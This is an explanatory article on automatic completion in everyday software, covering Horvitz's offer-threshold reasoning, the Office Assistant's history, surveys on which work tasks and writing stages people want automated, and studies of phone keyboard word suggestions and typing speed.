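# Automatic completion in everyday software: which tasks users want automated and which they resist

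## What automatic completion is, and when an offer is worth making

Automatic completion is a software feature that predicts what a user is about to type or do and supplies the rest. The simplest form fills in a word after the first few letters. Email programs, phone keyboards, spreadsheets, text editors and file managers now also finish sentences, write whole messages and propose operations on files. Some products predict with a statistical model of language or behaviour, and others use fixed rules. Both methods can guess wrong, which wastes the user's time or effort.

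The burden on the user depends largely on the form the help takes. A *suggestion* is text or an action that the software proposes and that takes effect only if the user accepts it. An *inline suggestion*, as in Gmail's Smart Compose, is one that appears at the cursor, usually in grey, and that the user can accept with one key. An *automatic change* is one that the software makes by itself and that stands unless the user notices and undoes it. Autocorrect on a phone makes such changes, and so does Excel when it converts some typed entries into dates. An *AI command* is a button or menu entry that runs an AI function only when the user chooses it. A *draft* is a whole message or passage that the software writes for the user to edit.

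| Form | Everyday example | Who starts it | What the user does to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Grey words that would finish a sentence in an email | The software | Keeps typing |
| Automatic change | A phone keyboard replaces "teh" with "the" | The software | Notices the change and undoes it, or turns the feature off |
| AI command | A "Summarize" button above a long document | The user | Leaves the button alone, or closes the result |
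| Draft | A full reply to an invitation, from a one-line instruction | Usually the user | Deletes or rewrites it before sending |

In practice the forms mix, since an AI command often produces a draft. It is useful to compare features by what happens when the user does nothing. An ignored suggestion disappears and an unread draft stays unsent, but an unnoticed automatic change goes out with the document. The *default*, the setting that applies if the user does nothing, therefore matters much more for automatic changes than for a button people can ignore.

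### Horvitz's threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, treats a program's decision to step in as a bet on what the user wants. Researchers at the time disagreed over whether to build "agents", programs that sense what a user is doing and act on it, or to improve the menus, icons and other controls that people work by hand. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, and the main difficulty was that an agent has to guess the user's goals.

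His test case was LookOut, a program for Microsoft's Outlook email software. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate how likely the user was to want to check the calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not determine the day, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user, so a bad guess did little harm.

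The reasoning behind those choices starts from four outcomes: the user either has the goal in question or does not, and the software either acts or stays idle. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Let B be the benefit of a right guess, that is, how much better off the user is when the software acts on a goal the user really has than when it does nothing. Let C be the cost of a wrong guess, or how much worse off the user is when the software acts on a goal the user does not have. If p is the probability that the guess is right, then acting, compared with doing nothing, gains the user on average

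pB − (1 − p)C

This is zero at

p* = C / (C + B)

and positive above it. Horvitz plots the expected utility of acting and of not acting as two straight lines against p and defines p* as the point where they cross; the formula is what comes out of setting the two equal. It gives the *offer threshold*, the probability of being right above which making an offer, or acting unasked, does more good than harm.

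Some invented figures show how far the threshold can move. Suppose an inline suggestion saves 2 seconds of typing when it is right and takes half a second to read when it is wrong. Then p* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = 0.2, so the suggestion is worth showing whenever it has a better than 20% chance of being right, and the feature can save time even if it is wrong most of the time. Now suppose the software makes the change unasked, again saving 2 seconds when right, but a wrong change takes 60 seconds to find and repair. The threshold becomes 60 / (60 + 2), or about 97%. At 90% accuracy, which would be excellent for a suggestion, a hundred of these changes save 180 seconds and waste 600.

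The software can also ask first. A question usually annoys less than an unwanted action and helps a little less than a wanted one, so there are two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the service. The software should stay quiet below the lower one, act above the upper one, and ask in between. Suppose an unwanted action takes 60 seconds to repair, as in the last example, and a question wastes half a second when the user does not want the service and saves 1.5 seconds, instead of 2, when the user does. Asking then beats silence above 25%, and acting beats asking only above about 99%. A quick question therefore leaves hardly any reason to act without asking, which is a decent argument for suggestions over automatic changes wherever repairs are slow.

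B and C also vary with circumstances. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, and less disruptive on a large screen where it covers nothing important. A user in a hurry loses more by going without help, so the threshold falls. Horvitz found from the behaviour of several LookOut users that people preferred to spend longer on a long message than on a short one before the calendar appeared, and LookOut's default delay was longer for longer messages.

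This calculation depends on the utilities and probabilities used. Someone has to put a value on half a second of distraction, and LookOut let users who disliked the defaults set the utilities, or set the thresholds directly. The probabilities must also be accurate. Software that assigns 97% to guesses that are right only 90% of the time will make the losing changes in the example above.

### The Office Assistant

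Two years before that paper, in January 1997, Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant, an animated character that offered help unasked. The default character was a paperclip that people came to call Clippy.

It grew out of Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, in *The Lumière Project* (1998), describe a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel that watched for menu searches, sudden pauses and undone commands, and used these to estimate how likely the user was to need help, and with what. Early in the project, human experts took the software's place. They sat in a separate room, watched the screens of people working on Excel tasks, and typed advice. They could work out what a user was trying to do, but were typically unsure of it, and their poor advice misled users, who took it seriously even though they knew the help system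 was experimental. When users tried the features it mentioned, the experts concluded that they had guessed right and sent more of the same. With practice, the experts gave advice more sparingly.

The prototype also offered unrequested help only above a probability threshold that the user could set with a slider. Horvitz calls this slider a "volume control" for interruptions in *Lumiere Project*, his history of the work. If the user ignored a help window, it displayed a brief apology and closed.

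Office 97 left out most of this restraint. Its Lumière-style inference ran only when the user asked for help. Horvitz and colleagues state that the Office team did not adopt the part that used probability or expected utility to decide when to offer help unprompted. A simpler set of rules made the character appear with tips, and Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried it would distract people. The Economist's *Son of paperclip* (2001) says the original timing method was replaced because it seemed too cautious, and that the cruder one made the paperclip appear more often.

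Steven Sinofsky gives the Office team's side in the Clippy chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*. Users found the programs bewildering and asked whichever colleague had mastered them, so the team set out to build that kind of help into the software. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any given moment. He was hurt when the researcher behind the technology complained publicly that Office had used too little of it. The researchers have the better case on timing alone, because their 1998 paper predates the quarrel and already describes what the product lacked. It is unknown whether their full method would have worked in software as large as Office.

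Both camps' accounts fit what went wrong for users. When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the paperclip displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter. Accepting its help opened a complicated series of forms, and most of the options went unused. Sinofsky calls this prompt "the mistake". Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for an undergraduate thesis at Stanford. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz also identified the prompt as the main fault and argued that such helpers should leave users feeling in control. The character itself played a part too. Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* found that an assistant's appearance, manners and even label could change how people responded.

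In the threshold, p has to be the probability that the user wants the service, which for the letter prompt means wanting help with a letter, not just writing one. People who type "Dear" and a name are writing letters, so the guess was presumably right nearly every time. But that was little evidence that they wanted help, and users who didn't want it had to deal with the prompt again with each new letter.

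Some users still liked the paperclip, and Swartz found that they thought it helpful or entertaining. Sinofsky wrote in Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, a blog post written while Office 12 was in development, that admirers were still sending letters, although almost all reviewers had panned the feature. Microsoft (2001) nonetheless turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP, saying the new version was easy enough to use without it.

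### Writing, control and reliance

Software can help with several parts of writing a letter. In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes proposed a psychological model in which writers move back and forth between a few mental processes, rather than passing through stages as earlier theory held. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes these processes. *Planning* is deciding what to say, which includes setting goals and finding and ordering ideas. *Translating* puts those ideas into sentences, *reviewing* checks and revises the result, and *monitoring* governs the switching between the other three. An inline suggestion does a little translating, and a spelling corrector does a little reviewing. Software that drafts a message from a one-line instruction does nearly all the translating and much of the planning, since it determines what the message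 will contain.

In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) later dropped planning and reviewing as separate processes, because writing a plan or revising a sentence is itself a small act of writing. He also acknowledged that the early model had left out motivation. The old names are still useful for describing which part of the job a piece of software takes on, and Reza and colleagues used them to sort 109 papers on AI writing tools.

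Handing over part of a task also affects the user's *agency*, which is their control over what the text says or what happens to a file. Researchers often ask people about their *sense* of agency instead, which *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines as the feeling of having control over actions. The two can differ, since someone who accepts one suggestion after another may feel in control even though the software has chosen most of the words.

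*Ownership* is the writer's sense that the finished text is their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes this feeling from legal ownership. It can also be separate from authorship, since people may claim to be the authors of AI-generated text that does not feel like theirs (*Vibe Interventions*). *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people felt less ownership the less they wrote themselves, and in which paragraph-length suggestions could improve the writing while weakening the sense of ownership.

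*Over-reliance* means accepting the software's output when it is wrong, or when the user would have done better without it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour. Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to it, and overdependence is a lasting pattern of substituting the software's output for one's own judgment. Microsoft's transparency note for its Copilot assistant, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), covers only users who accept incorrect or incomplete output. The opposite error is rejecting correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "under-reliance". An *acceptance rate*, the share of suggestions shown that users accept, does not measure any of this, because accepting a wrong suggestion raises the rate just as accepting a good one does.

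Over-reliance also raises the threshold for making an offer. The 20% threshold is based on the assumption that a wrong suggestion wastes half a second, because the user reads it and moves on. If users accept one in fifty wrong suggestions, and each of these mistakes takes 60 seconds to correct, the average time lost per wrong suggestion rises from 0.5 to 1.7 seconds, and the threshold rises from 20% to about 46%. If nobody catches the mistake, the harm depends on its consequences, and the person who receives the message may bear part of it.

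Better estimates of the drawbacks would fix that part of the calculation, but they would not help with people who want to do the task themselves, even when the software would do it well. Horvitz considers whether the user has a goal, such as getting a meeting into the calendar. It hardly matters who types a calendar entry, but it often matters who does the writing in other tasks. Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers and found that those who care mostly about content, such as academics, wanted above all to own the planning, while creative writers and others who care about form wanted control over putting ideas into words and reviewing the result. They also cite research in which some writers saw the struggle with writer's block as part of being a writer, and software that supplied perfect ideas on demand would take that struggle away.

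The formula can accommodate such people. If a user would rather do the task, then B, the benefit of having the software do it, is negative, and acting isn't worthwhile even if the software is certain to guess right. Horvitz's framework allows negative values, and a LookOut user could have entered one. But a designer who measures B in seconds saved will not discover this, because a letter of condolence and an expenses form may take equally long to type. A more accurate model doesn't solve the problem either, because it only raises p, the probability of a right guess.

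## What workers and writers say they want to hand over

Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which tasks they would rather do themselves (*Future of Work with AI Agents*, 2025). They also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners how well AI could do the same work. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks.

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Shao and colleagues kept the tasks that people can do on a computer and that they do at least monthly. They asked about AI agents, which are programs that plan a job of several steps and carry it out using other software. These agents do much more than finish a sentence, but many of the tasks are ordinary office work, such as scheduling, keeping records and writing to people.

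### How workers rated their tasks

Each participant talked about their work in a short recorded interview, then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they first said how much they would worry about losing their job if an AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then rated how much they would want an AI to do the task, assuming it could do all of it, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely"). Shao and colleagues chose this order so that people would consider the drawbacks before answering.

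Shao and colleagues count an average worker rating above 3 as a positive attitude, and 46.1% of tasks met that cut-off. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A worker who answers 2 ("slightly") still wants some help, so the other 53.9% include some tasks that workers would share. Strong feelings were rare, with only 7.1% of tasks averaging 4 or more and 6.2% averaging 2 or less.

Workers who answered 3 or higher could tick reasons. They chose freeing up time for higher-value work in 69.4% of cases, the task being repetitive or tedious in 46.6%, better quality in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. Research on email drafting has found that the reasons people give can be a poor guide to what they choose.

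In the interviews, 28.0% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings when describing how they pictured using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared that it would replace them, and 16.3% said it lacked human qualities. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, presents the 45% as a share of everyone surveyed, but it is 45% of the 28%, or about 13% of participants.

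The table lists some of the office tasks from the 20 that workers most wanted to hand over and the 20 they least wanted to hand over.

| Task | Occupation | Average desire (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments with clients | Tax preparers | 5.00 |
| Recording corrections to earlier pay | Payroll clerks | 4.60 |
| Converting files for print or the internet | Desktop publishers | 4.50 |
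| Keeping logs of activities and finished work | Data entry keyers | 4.25 |
| Writing to people about licensing decisions and appeals | Compliance officers | 4.25 |
| Assigning stories to writers | Editors | 1.80 |
| Creating designs and sample layouts | Graphic designers | 1.78 |
| Preparing and checking accounting records | Accountants and auditors | 1.75 |
| Cataloguing books and other library materials | Librarians | 1.67 |
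| Setting schedules and keeping track of clerical staff's work | Secretaries | 1.67 |
| Writing articles, editorials or newsletters | Editors | 1.60 |
| Asking possible vendors what materials they have | Logistics analysts | 1.50 |

The ranking is imprecise. Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks account for about 5% of the variation in desire for automation, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and general attitudes to AI. The rest is disagreement among people rating the same task, or chance. In their model, a task typically differs from the average by about a quarter of a point, while individual ratings of the same task vary by about 1.1 points. The survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average, and an average of eight such ratings is typically off by about 0.4 points by chance. A task's place in the table may therefore depend more on who happened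 to rate it than on the task itself.

Shao and colleagues also ran the model on 238 tasks they had selected because raters agreed about them and their average ratings were far from the middle. The share for these tasks was 40.5%, up from 5%, but selecting tasks this way was bound to raise it somewhat.

Results that pool many tasks should be more reliable than results for single tasks. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3, compared with 46.1% across the whole survey. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive, but added, "No content creation."

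### How much involvement workers want to keep

Wanting help with a task can mean wanting to be rid of it or wanting to share it. To separate these, Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement:

- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input to do its best.
- H3: person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
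- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers most often chose H3, equal partnership, in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. The AI experts mostly put "Proofreaders and Copy Markers", a related occupation, at H1. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers wanted a level of human involvement two steps higher than the experts thought necessary on 16.4% of tasks.

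Shao and colleagues read these answers as the level of involvement workers desire, but the question was how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively. A payroll clerk who would love to hand over corrections but expects an AI to get them wrong should answer H4 or H5. Some of the gap between workers and experts may therefore reflect disagreement about what AI could do in 2025. Distrust of AI's accuracy was also the most common fear in the interviews.

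### The four zones

The experts rated how well AI could do each task at the time. Combining their ratings with the workers' gives four zones:

| | Experts: AI is capable | Experts: AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green Light", 43.1% of tasks | "R&D Opportunity", 12.7% |
| **Workers don't** | "Red Light", 31.6% | "Low Priority", 12.6% |

The top row adds up to 55.8%, so the cut-off for desire here must be looser than the one behind the 46.1%. Desire and capability were only weakly correlated (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match). Investors seem to have paid little attention to what workers want. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies funded by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator with the tasks their products would serve, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the two zones workers don't want automated. Those zones hold 44.2% of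 the tasks, so choosing companies without regard to workers' wishes would have produced about the same share.

The capability ratings describe the AI of early 2025, and later systems are more capable. At the time, the experts judged that mathematicians' work mostly needed continuous human involvement, and one mathematician in the interviews called AI "useless at this moment". AI systems have since proved long-standing open conjectures. As capability rises, tasks move from the right-hand column to the left. Some "R&D Opportunity" tasks become "Green Light", and some "Low Priority" tasks, whose automation workers could ignore while AI did them badly, become "Red Light". Even in 2025, the experts' agreement on capability was only 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

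Workers' wishes may have changed as well, but nobody appears to have repeated the survey. By mid-2026 Stanford SALT Lab had announced JobBench, a test of AI agents built on WORKBank, but not a second round of ratings. The closest newer evidence comes from a different team. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, using almost the same question about desire. Its 45 tasks, in nine areas, included some from private life, and each person rated one task per area. All the participants had used AI before, so the sample leaves out people who avoid it.

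Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than physical health, mental health or professional ones. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had already used it for the task, or expected to save money, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for other factors.

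Participants open to some automation also described how they wanted the AI to work. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or suggestions, and 48% asked for the AI to do the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review or decide. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some control. The 8.8% figure is weak evidence that people want final authority, although they may not think to mention something they take for granted.

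### Which parts of writing people guard

Writing appears at both ends of the WORKBank table. Compliance officers wanted to hand over the writing of their letters, while editors wanted to keep writing their articles themselves. Interviews by Reza and colleagues help explain the difference. Writers wanted to keep control of the planning or the wording, depending on which they saw as their main contribution.

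One novelist's willingness to delegate writing depended on the kind of text. In fiction, the novelist felt most ownership over the sentences and less over the ideas, which often seemed to be "out in the ether culturally already". This writer was happy to delegate most of the write-up of research papers, because the rules for those are so rigid and the interesting part was the research itself. The novelist also breaks grammar rules in fiction for effect and did not want an AI to correct this, but a hobbyist fantasy writer called grammar and spelling a "menial task" with no bearing on a writer's voice.

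That hobbyist also used AI for some of the invention, asking it for a starting prompt and a setting in order to get to the writing sooner. The hobbyist insisted on writing the dialogue and characters' thoughts but was willing to let AI describe places, because the hobbyist felt weak at that. "Creative writing" is therefore too coarse a category to capture what even one writer wants to hand over in a single story.

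Reza and colleagues found that writers delegated more to AI when they were short of time, when the text mattered little, when they doubted their own skill, and when they trusted the AI. One writer said that the AI could do "almost all the work" on an unimportant email, but that on an important project it would only propose changes for the writer to accept or reject.

Writers also insisted on suggestions they could refuse, and some felt that text inserted directly would weaken their ownership. They wanted a switch to silence the AI while they concentrated, or to stop it correcting something deliberately odd. Reza and colleagues found no system in the papers they reviewed that offered such a switch in normal use. Half of the 20 creative writing systems they classified were active co-writers, which put substantial text straight into the piece. They consider this the design most likely to threaten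 ownership. Only one researcher classified the systems, though, and all the papers came from one digital library.

The interviews are good evidence that these distinctions exist, but not of how common they are. All 15 writers were under 35 and had used ChatGPT, so the group included nobody who had refused AI altogether.

*Co-Writing with AI* (Bodei, Brumby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 students at UK universities about academic writing, few of them established researchers: 52 undergraduates, 48 master's students and 7 doctoral students. 55% typically used AI for coming up with ideas, 46% for planning, 44% for drafting, 43% for reviewing and 41% for finding sources. Most used it at one to three of these five stages, and only 9% used it at all five.

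Among students who used AI at the reviewing stage, 75% used it to check grammar and spelling, 43% had it point out unclear passages, and 36% wanted general feedback. About a third of the whole sample used AI as a proofreader. Uses at the drafting stage were more mixed. Among students who used AI there, 49% gave it a rough paragraph to improve and then chose among its suggestions, 41% had it rephrase awkward sentences, and 34% had it turn bullet points into paragraphs.

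The figure for ideas conflicts less than it first appears to with the findings of Reza and colleagues, whose academic writers guarded that stage. Of the students who used AI for ideas, 54% wanted a general explanation of the topic and 37% had it generate ideas to choose from, so perhaps one student in five let AI propose the ideas. Students may also feel less attached to an essay topic set by a lecturer than researchers do to a research question. And the survey measured use, not preference, so some students with deadlines may have handed over work they would have liked to keep.

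Bodei and colleagues also found that students who drafted without AI averaged 4.45 on a five-point scale for authorial identity, while those who drafted with it averaged 3.73. The gap was similar for reviewing, smaller for planning, and absent for ideas. Confidence in writing hardly differed between the groups at any stage. These students seem to tie their identity as authors to the wording more than to the ideas, which is closer to the novelist's view than to that of the academics Reza and colleagues studied. The comparison can't show whether people who care less about authorship turn to AI or whether using it makes them care less. It is also one of 55 comparisons, many based on single questions. Some students may have hidden their use, since 21% said their department banned AI in assessed work.

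### Tedious to whom?

People often sum up such findings by saying that workers want AI to take the tedious work and leave the creative work alone. Stanford HAI states the first half in almost those words. Considerable evidence supports this summary. Record keeping fills much of the top of the WORKBank list, the arts sector was among the least willing, and Wheeler and colleagues found that fear of lost fulfilment lowers desire for automation. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) summarizes workshops by Woodruff and colleagues in which 54 knowledge workers from seven industries often expected AI to do menial work and people to review it.

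The summary is less accurate for particular tasks. The 20 tasks in WORKBank that workers least wanted to hand over include three that sound like chores: cataloguing library materials, tracing lost baggage and keying information into a computer for a layout. Some may rank there because the samples were small. Others may involve judgment that isn't obvious from the job title, as cataloguing an unusual book does. Contacting vendors and contacting passengers also ranked near the bottom, and although neither task is creative, both involve dealing with people.

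Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, weaker than expected if tedium were the main reason for wanting a task automated. Some people would hand over work they like to save time, and others would keep work they dislike because they don't trust anyone else with it or because their job depends on it. Desire for automation correlated nearly as strongly with worry about losing the job (−0.22).

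People who do the same work also disagree about what to automate. Shao and colleagues report interviews with two professional editors who proofread. One, who checks marketing material over several passes, was "resistant" to AI and, if forced to use it, would weigh each grammar suggestion before adopting it. The other, who had more than ten years' experience, already used Google's Gemini to expand short notes into emails and hoped to use AI more for proofreading and editing within a couple of months. Proofreading was also the most common use of AI in reviewing among the students surveyed by Bodei and colleagues. A grammar checker therefore spares many students a chore but intrudes on the first editor's paid work.

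AI may also take over work that people enjoy. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, had 202 US workers rate how meaningful they found 171 computer tasks, then used a language model to extend the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. Tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up scored higher on happiness and freedom than other tasks. They also scored higher on creativity, but that result is weaker because it disappeared when the researchers used only the human ratings. The researchers used patents to estimate which tasks AI could affect, so the study doesn't show that anyone has automated them. The findings do suggest that someone will have to decide to leave people the work they enjoy, because AI's technical limits won't ensure it.

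People don't always insist on doing their own writing, either. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users told Gallup they now spend less time writing at work. They are probably glad to give up some of that writing. One writer interviewed by Reza and colleagues happily lets Gmail finish emails with "Yours sincerely", but sees the irony of pressing Tab to be sincere.

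## Word suggestions on phone keyboards

The word suggestions above a phone keyboard automate very little of the writing. By the time "problem" appears there, the user has usually chosen that word and typed half of it, so the suggestion only replaces a few taps, and hardly anyone minds. The suggestions are expected to make typing faster, but researchers have repeatedly found that people who use them type more slowly.

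### How the keyboard picks its words

Word suggestions began as a communication aid for people with disabilities, according to *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption of Word Suggestions* (Roy, Berlioux and colleagues, 2021). The simplest systems look up dictionary words that fit the letters typed so far. Better ones rank those words by how common they are and how likely they are to follow the preceding words, so "see you tom" brings up "tomorrow" before "tomato". The suggestion bar usually shows three candidates, with the most likely in the middle, and changes after every keystroke. It can also suggest the next word before the user starts typing it.

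Autocorrection relies on similar guesses but changes the text automatically. Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed and Errors*, built software that imitated Android's keyboard features for an experiment. It replaced an apparent misspelling if a dictionary word was fewer than three edits away, where an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one letter. Some phones show the letters exactly as typed in the left-hand slot of the suggestion bar, and tapping that slot prevents the correction.

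### Looking, reading, deciding and tapping

To use a suggestion, the user looks up from the keys, reads the options, decides whether one is right, taps it and looks back at the keys. A count of keystrokes saved does not include these steps.

Suppose someone has typed "prob" and wants "problem". Four keystrokes remain, counting the space that the keyboard adds after a chosen word. At a quarter of a second each, typing them takes 1 second. Suppose also that looking up at the suggestions takes 0.2 seconds, reading 0.3, deciding 0.2, tapping 0.3 and looking back 0.2. Using the suggestion then takes 1.2 seconds, which is 0.2 seconds longer than typing, even though the software guessed correctly.

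A slower typist, who needs half a second per key, would take 2 seconds to finish the word, so picking it saves 0.8 seconds. But this typist also looks at the bar when the word isn't there, which wastes 0.9 seconds. Looking saves time overall only if more than about 53% of looks end in a pick. This is the offer threshold applied to the user's decision to look.

The times in this example are invented, but the 1-second pause is close to the average of 0.97 seconds that Alharbi and colleagues measured between the last keystroke and the pick. In *How We Type with Word Suggestions*, Li and Feit (2025) tracked the eyes of people who regularly use suggestions as they typed on their own phones, and found that 68% of looks at the suggestions ended without a pick. At that rate, the slower typist in the example would lose about 36 seconds per hundred looks.

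The algorithm's performance caused only about half of the failed checks. In 43.6% of cases, people typed the word by hand even though they had looked directly at the correct suggestion. They may have recognized it too late or found it easier to keep typing.

Users can be more selective about when they look at the suggestion bar, either by checking it only when typing words above a certain length or by typing a few letters of each word first. Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied both habits. Each should reduce wasted looks, but users have to remember the rule while thinking about their message.

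### Measurements of typing speed

Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, tested how readily a keyboard should offer suggestions. People copied text using a keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but they typed more slowly on average because checking and using the suggestions took more time than the saved keystrokes would have taken.

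Three years later, a much larger study, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), analysed typing by 37,370 volunteers, who each copied 15 English sentences on a typing-test website using their own phones. The researchers inferred from changes in the text whether a person had used autocorrection, the suggestion bar or neither. People who used only autocorrection averaged 43.4 words per minute, compared with 34.8 for those who used neither and 32.8 for those who used only the suggestion bar. Sunjun Kim, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards* that thinking about suggestions often takes longer than typing the letters.

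That explanation is plausible, but these averages aren't enough to establish it. Slow typists may use the suggestion bar more often, and fast, careless ones may trigger more autocorrections. The volunteers had also chosen to visit a typing-test site, and their average age was 24. In a subsample of 1,475 Americans that Palin and colleagues chose to better match the US population, neither group differed significantly from people who used no help.

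In *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed*, Lehmann, Kornecki and colleagues (2023) used data from 15,162 people and adjusted for each person's natural typing speed. Slower typists used suggestions more, and using them slowed those typists further. This is the best evidence that the suggestion bar itself slows typing, because the sample is large and the comparison accounts for the most obvious difference between users.

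Alharbi and colleagues also found that people typed more slowly with suggestions, in a study of 150 people copying phrases on Android phones. Words picked from the suggestion bar took about two seconds longer than the average word. Part of that difference comes from length, since picked words averaged seven letters and words in the phrases averaged about four. The reported timings also seem inconsistent, because the average word is said to have taken 5 seconds, while the average speed of 33 words per minute implies less than 2.

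More accurate suggestions don't always make typing faster. In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, 36 people typed on a computer, tablet or phone while the researchers controlled how many keystrokes the suggestions could save. People used more accurate suggestions more often and were much more satisfied with them, but they typed faster only at the highest accuracy, and only on tablets and phones. Alharbi and colleagues built a suggestion bar that contained the right word 94% of the time, yet people typed more slowly in phrases where they used it.

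Newer measurements at the scale of the 2019 study are scarce. Leino, Laine and colleagues (2024) released recordings of more than 55,000 people typing in English or Finnish in *ITE Typing dataset*, but the recordings date from 2019 and 2020. The 2025 eye-tracking study again found that checking suggestions reduced typing speed. Most of these experiments had people copy text, so they couldn't show whether suggestions steer people towards predictable wording.

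### A simulated typist

If suggestions slow people down, a typist who cared only about speed and accuracy should mostly ignore them. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry Design* (Li and Feit, 2026) tested this idea with WSTypist, a simulated typist that learns by trial and error which habits earn the highest score. It practises on 1,080 words from the eye-tracking study.

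WSTypist, a simulated typist, can look at only one place at a time. Looking at the keys helps it hit the right one, and looking at the text helps it catch errors. Looking at the suggestion bar shows whether the word is there and how to spell it, but the bar keeps changing, so this information is out of date once it looks away. Each shift of gaze takes 200 milliseconds. WSTypist also has an imperfect memory of what it has typed, sometimes misspells words, and needs longer to read rare ones. Every 50 milliseconds it chooses where to look and whether to type a letter, delete one, pick a suggestion or wait.

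At the end of each word it receives a score:

score = (1 − E^β) − γ(T / L) + P × (1 if it picked a suggestion, otherwise 0)

E is the error rate in the finished word, T is the time taken and L is the word's length. The numbers β and γ set how much errors and slowness matter. P, which Li and Feit call "Suggestion Reliance", is a bonus for picking a suggestion, even when typing the word by hand would have been as quick and accurate.

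The table compares people's average behaviour with the simulation, with and without that bonus.

| | People | WSTypist | WSTypist without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words picked from the bar | 18% | 19% | 7% |
| Words for which the typist checked the bar but picked nothing | 38% | 41% | 20% |
| Share of looking time spent on the bar | 20% | 17% | 8% |
| Words per minute | 42.7 | 38.4 | 39.3 |
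| Error rate in the finished text | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Without the bonus, the simulated typist picked far fewer suggestions than people do and was slightly faster, but it left slightly more errors. Speed and accuracy, as the model represents them, therefore account for less than half of people's picks. The bonus may represent a wish to save mental effort, pleasure at seeing the expected word, or habit, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. Li and Feit tuned the bonus to match human behaviour, which partly explains the close match in the first row. They also say that a simulated typist without the bonus has trouble learning useful ways to use suggestions, so some of the drop to 7% may come from the training method.

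Li and Feit then used WSTypist to test other keyboard designs. As the share of words correctly suggested before completion rose from 20% to 80%, the simulated typist picked more suggestions. At 80%, though, failed checks jumped and speed fell, apparently because the simulated typist had learned to rely on correct suggestions that didn't always appear. Li and Feit recommend an accuracy of 60–70% unless an algorithm can go well beyond 80%. This advice is surprising because it rests on a simulation, whereas real people using phones in the experiment by Roy and colleagues typed fastest with the most accurate suggestions. However, the two teams defined accuracy differently, so the results don't directly conflict.

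Moving the top suggestion into the text helped the simulated typist more, raising its speed from 38.4 to 42.3 words per minute, and to 45.1 when accepting a suggestion took no longer than an ordinary keystroke. The typist shifted its gaze less often because it already looked at the text to check for errors. Nobody has yet confirmed these gains with human typists using this design.

### Why people keep the bar

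Some people keep word suggestions on because ignoring them takes hardly any time. Palin and colleagues describe an earlier three-week study by Buschek and colleagues in which 27 of 30 people used word prediction, but for only about 1.6% of their words.

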